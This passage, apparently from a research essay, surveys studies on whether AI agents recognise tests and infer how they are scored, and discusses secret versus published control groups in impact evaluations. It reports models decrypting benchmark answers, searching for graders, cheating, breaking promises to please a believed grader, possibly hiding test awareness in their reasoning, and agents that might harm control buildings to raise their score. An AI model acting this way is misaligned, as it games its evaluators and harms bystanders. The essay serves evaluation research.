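### Can current models tell how they are scored?

A simple controller can learn by trial and error to harm the control group without knowing that anyone is making a comparison. Hiding the comparison could therefore matter more for agents built on language models, which can reason about their evaluation before they act.

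Such agents often recognize tests. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized a benchmark of difficult web searches and decrypted the answers. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audits of the later Claude Mythos 5.2 linked an internal awareness of being tested to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that these figures do not show how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

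Models also reason about how they are scored. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that, during part of o3's training, the share of safety tests in which the model wrote that it was in a safety test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model also reasoned more often about rewards, graders and monitoring in both safety and ability tests, and it sometimes searched its environment for a grader it assumed was there. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in a later security incident seemed to be acting mainly to learn how an evaluation scored them, and that they shared what they found.

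The written reasoning may understate this awareness. The news site Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a safety test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have noticed less, or it may have noticed as much but written about it less. OpenAI had the same difficulty with o3. In one test, the share of samples with reasoning about grading and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between late training and release, and the researchers could not yet tell whether the model had stopped thinking about them or only stopped mentioning them.

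A model's beliefs about its grader can strongly affect its behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a late version of o3 from before its safety training on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and the other that it rewards honesty. In a test where finishing the task required breaking a promise, the first copy broke it 87% of the time and the second 9%. With a version from earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%, which suggests that further reinforcement learning had made the model more responsive to what it thought the grader rewarded.

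These copies acted on beliefs the researchers had made up. An agent that wrongly believes a neighboring building is a control might likewise harm that building, even though it would gain nothing. Secrecy makes such mistakes more likely, just as it led loan applicants to make useless or harmful changes to their records.

An agent's behavior may depend more on knowing what a test measures than on knowing that it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests and in real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. If this holds for impact rewards, hiding the formula would achieve more than hiding the fact that the agent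 is being evaluated.

A small test on another model seems to conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and added one line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. The line reduced cheating from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The test was quick and covered one task. The added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result may be consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's finding.

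Developers can make tests harder to recognize. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes having a new model continue real conversations from which identifying details have been removed. An impact evaluation doesn't need a staged test, because the evaluator can measure the agent's ordinary work. But the agent may still infer the comparison from its reward, its instructions or general knowledge of how people evaluate such systems. None of these studies tested whether an agent can identify its own comparison group.

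### Who can check a secret comparison?

Secrecy also hides the estimator from people with a legitimate interest in it. A building owner whose energy bills rise cannot object that the AI system is using the building to improve its score if nobody has told the owner it is a control. Researchers are also less likely to find errors in a method they cannot examine. Ody and colleagues, for example, could not have measured the effect of Medicare's new claim form if the risk formula had been secret.

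Secrecy may harm some agents more than others. In Ghalme and colleagues' loan simulations, it did the most harm to qualified people with few connections, who saw too few decisions to guess the rule. If several firms' agents competed under a secret impact formula, those with the most copies and the longest records would learn it first, and a newcomer doing equally good work would score lower.

An evaluator who keeps the list of controls secret could also swap controls after seeing the results. To make such a change detectable, the evaluator could leave a sealed copy of the list with an independent auditor before the agent starts. The auditor could also check the baseline without showing it to the agent, although outsiders would then have to trust the auditor.

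Fresh random draws need much less secrecy. The evaluator can publish the candidate pool and the drawing method in advance, then publish the draw and the controls' outcomes after each period. Anyone could check the calculation, and the agent would learn nothing about the next draw. The agent could still try to harm every building in the pool, but the owners would also know which buildings are in it and could watch for a rise in energy use across all of them.
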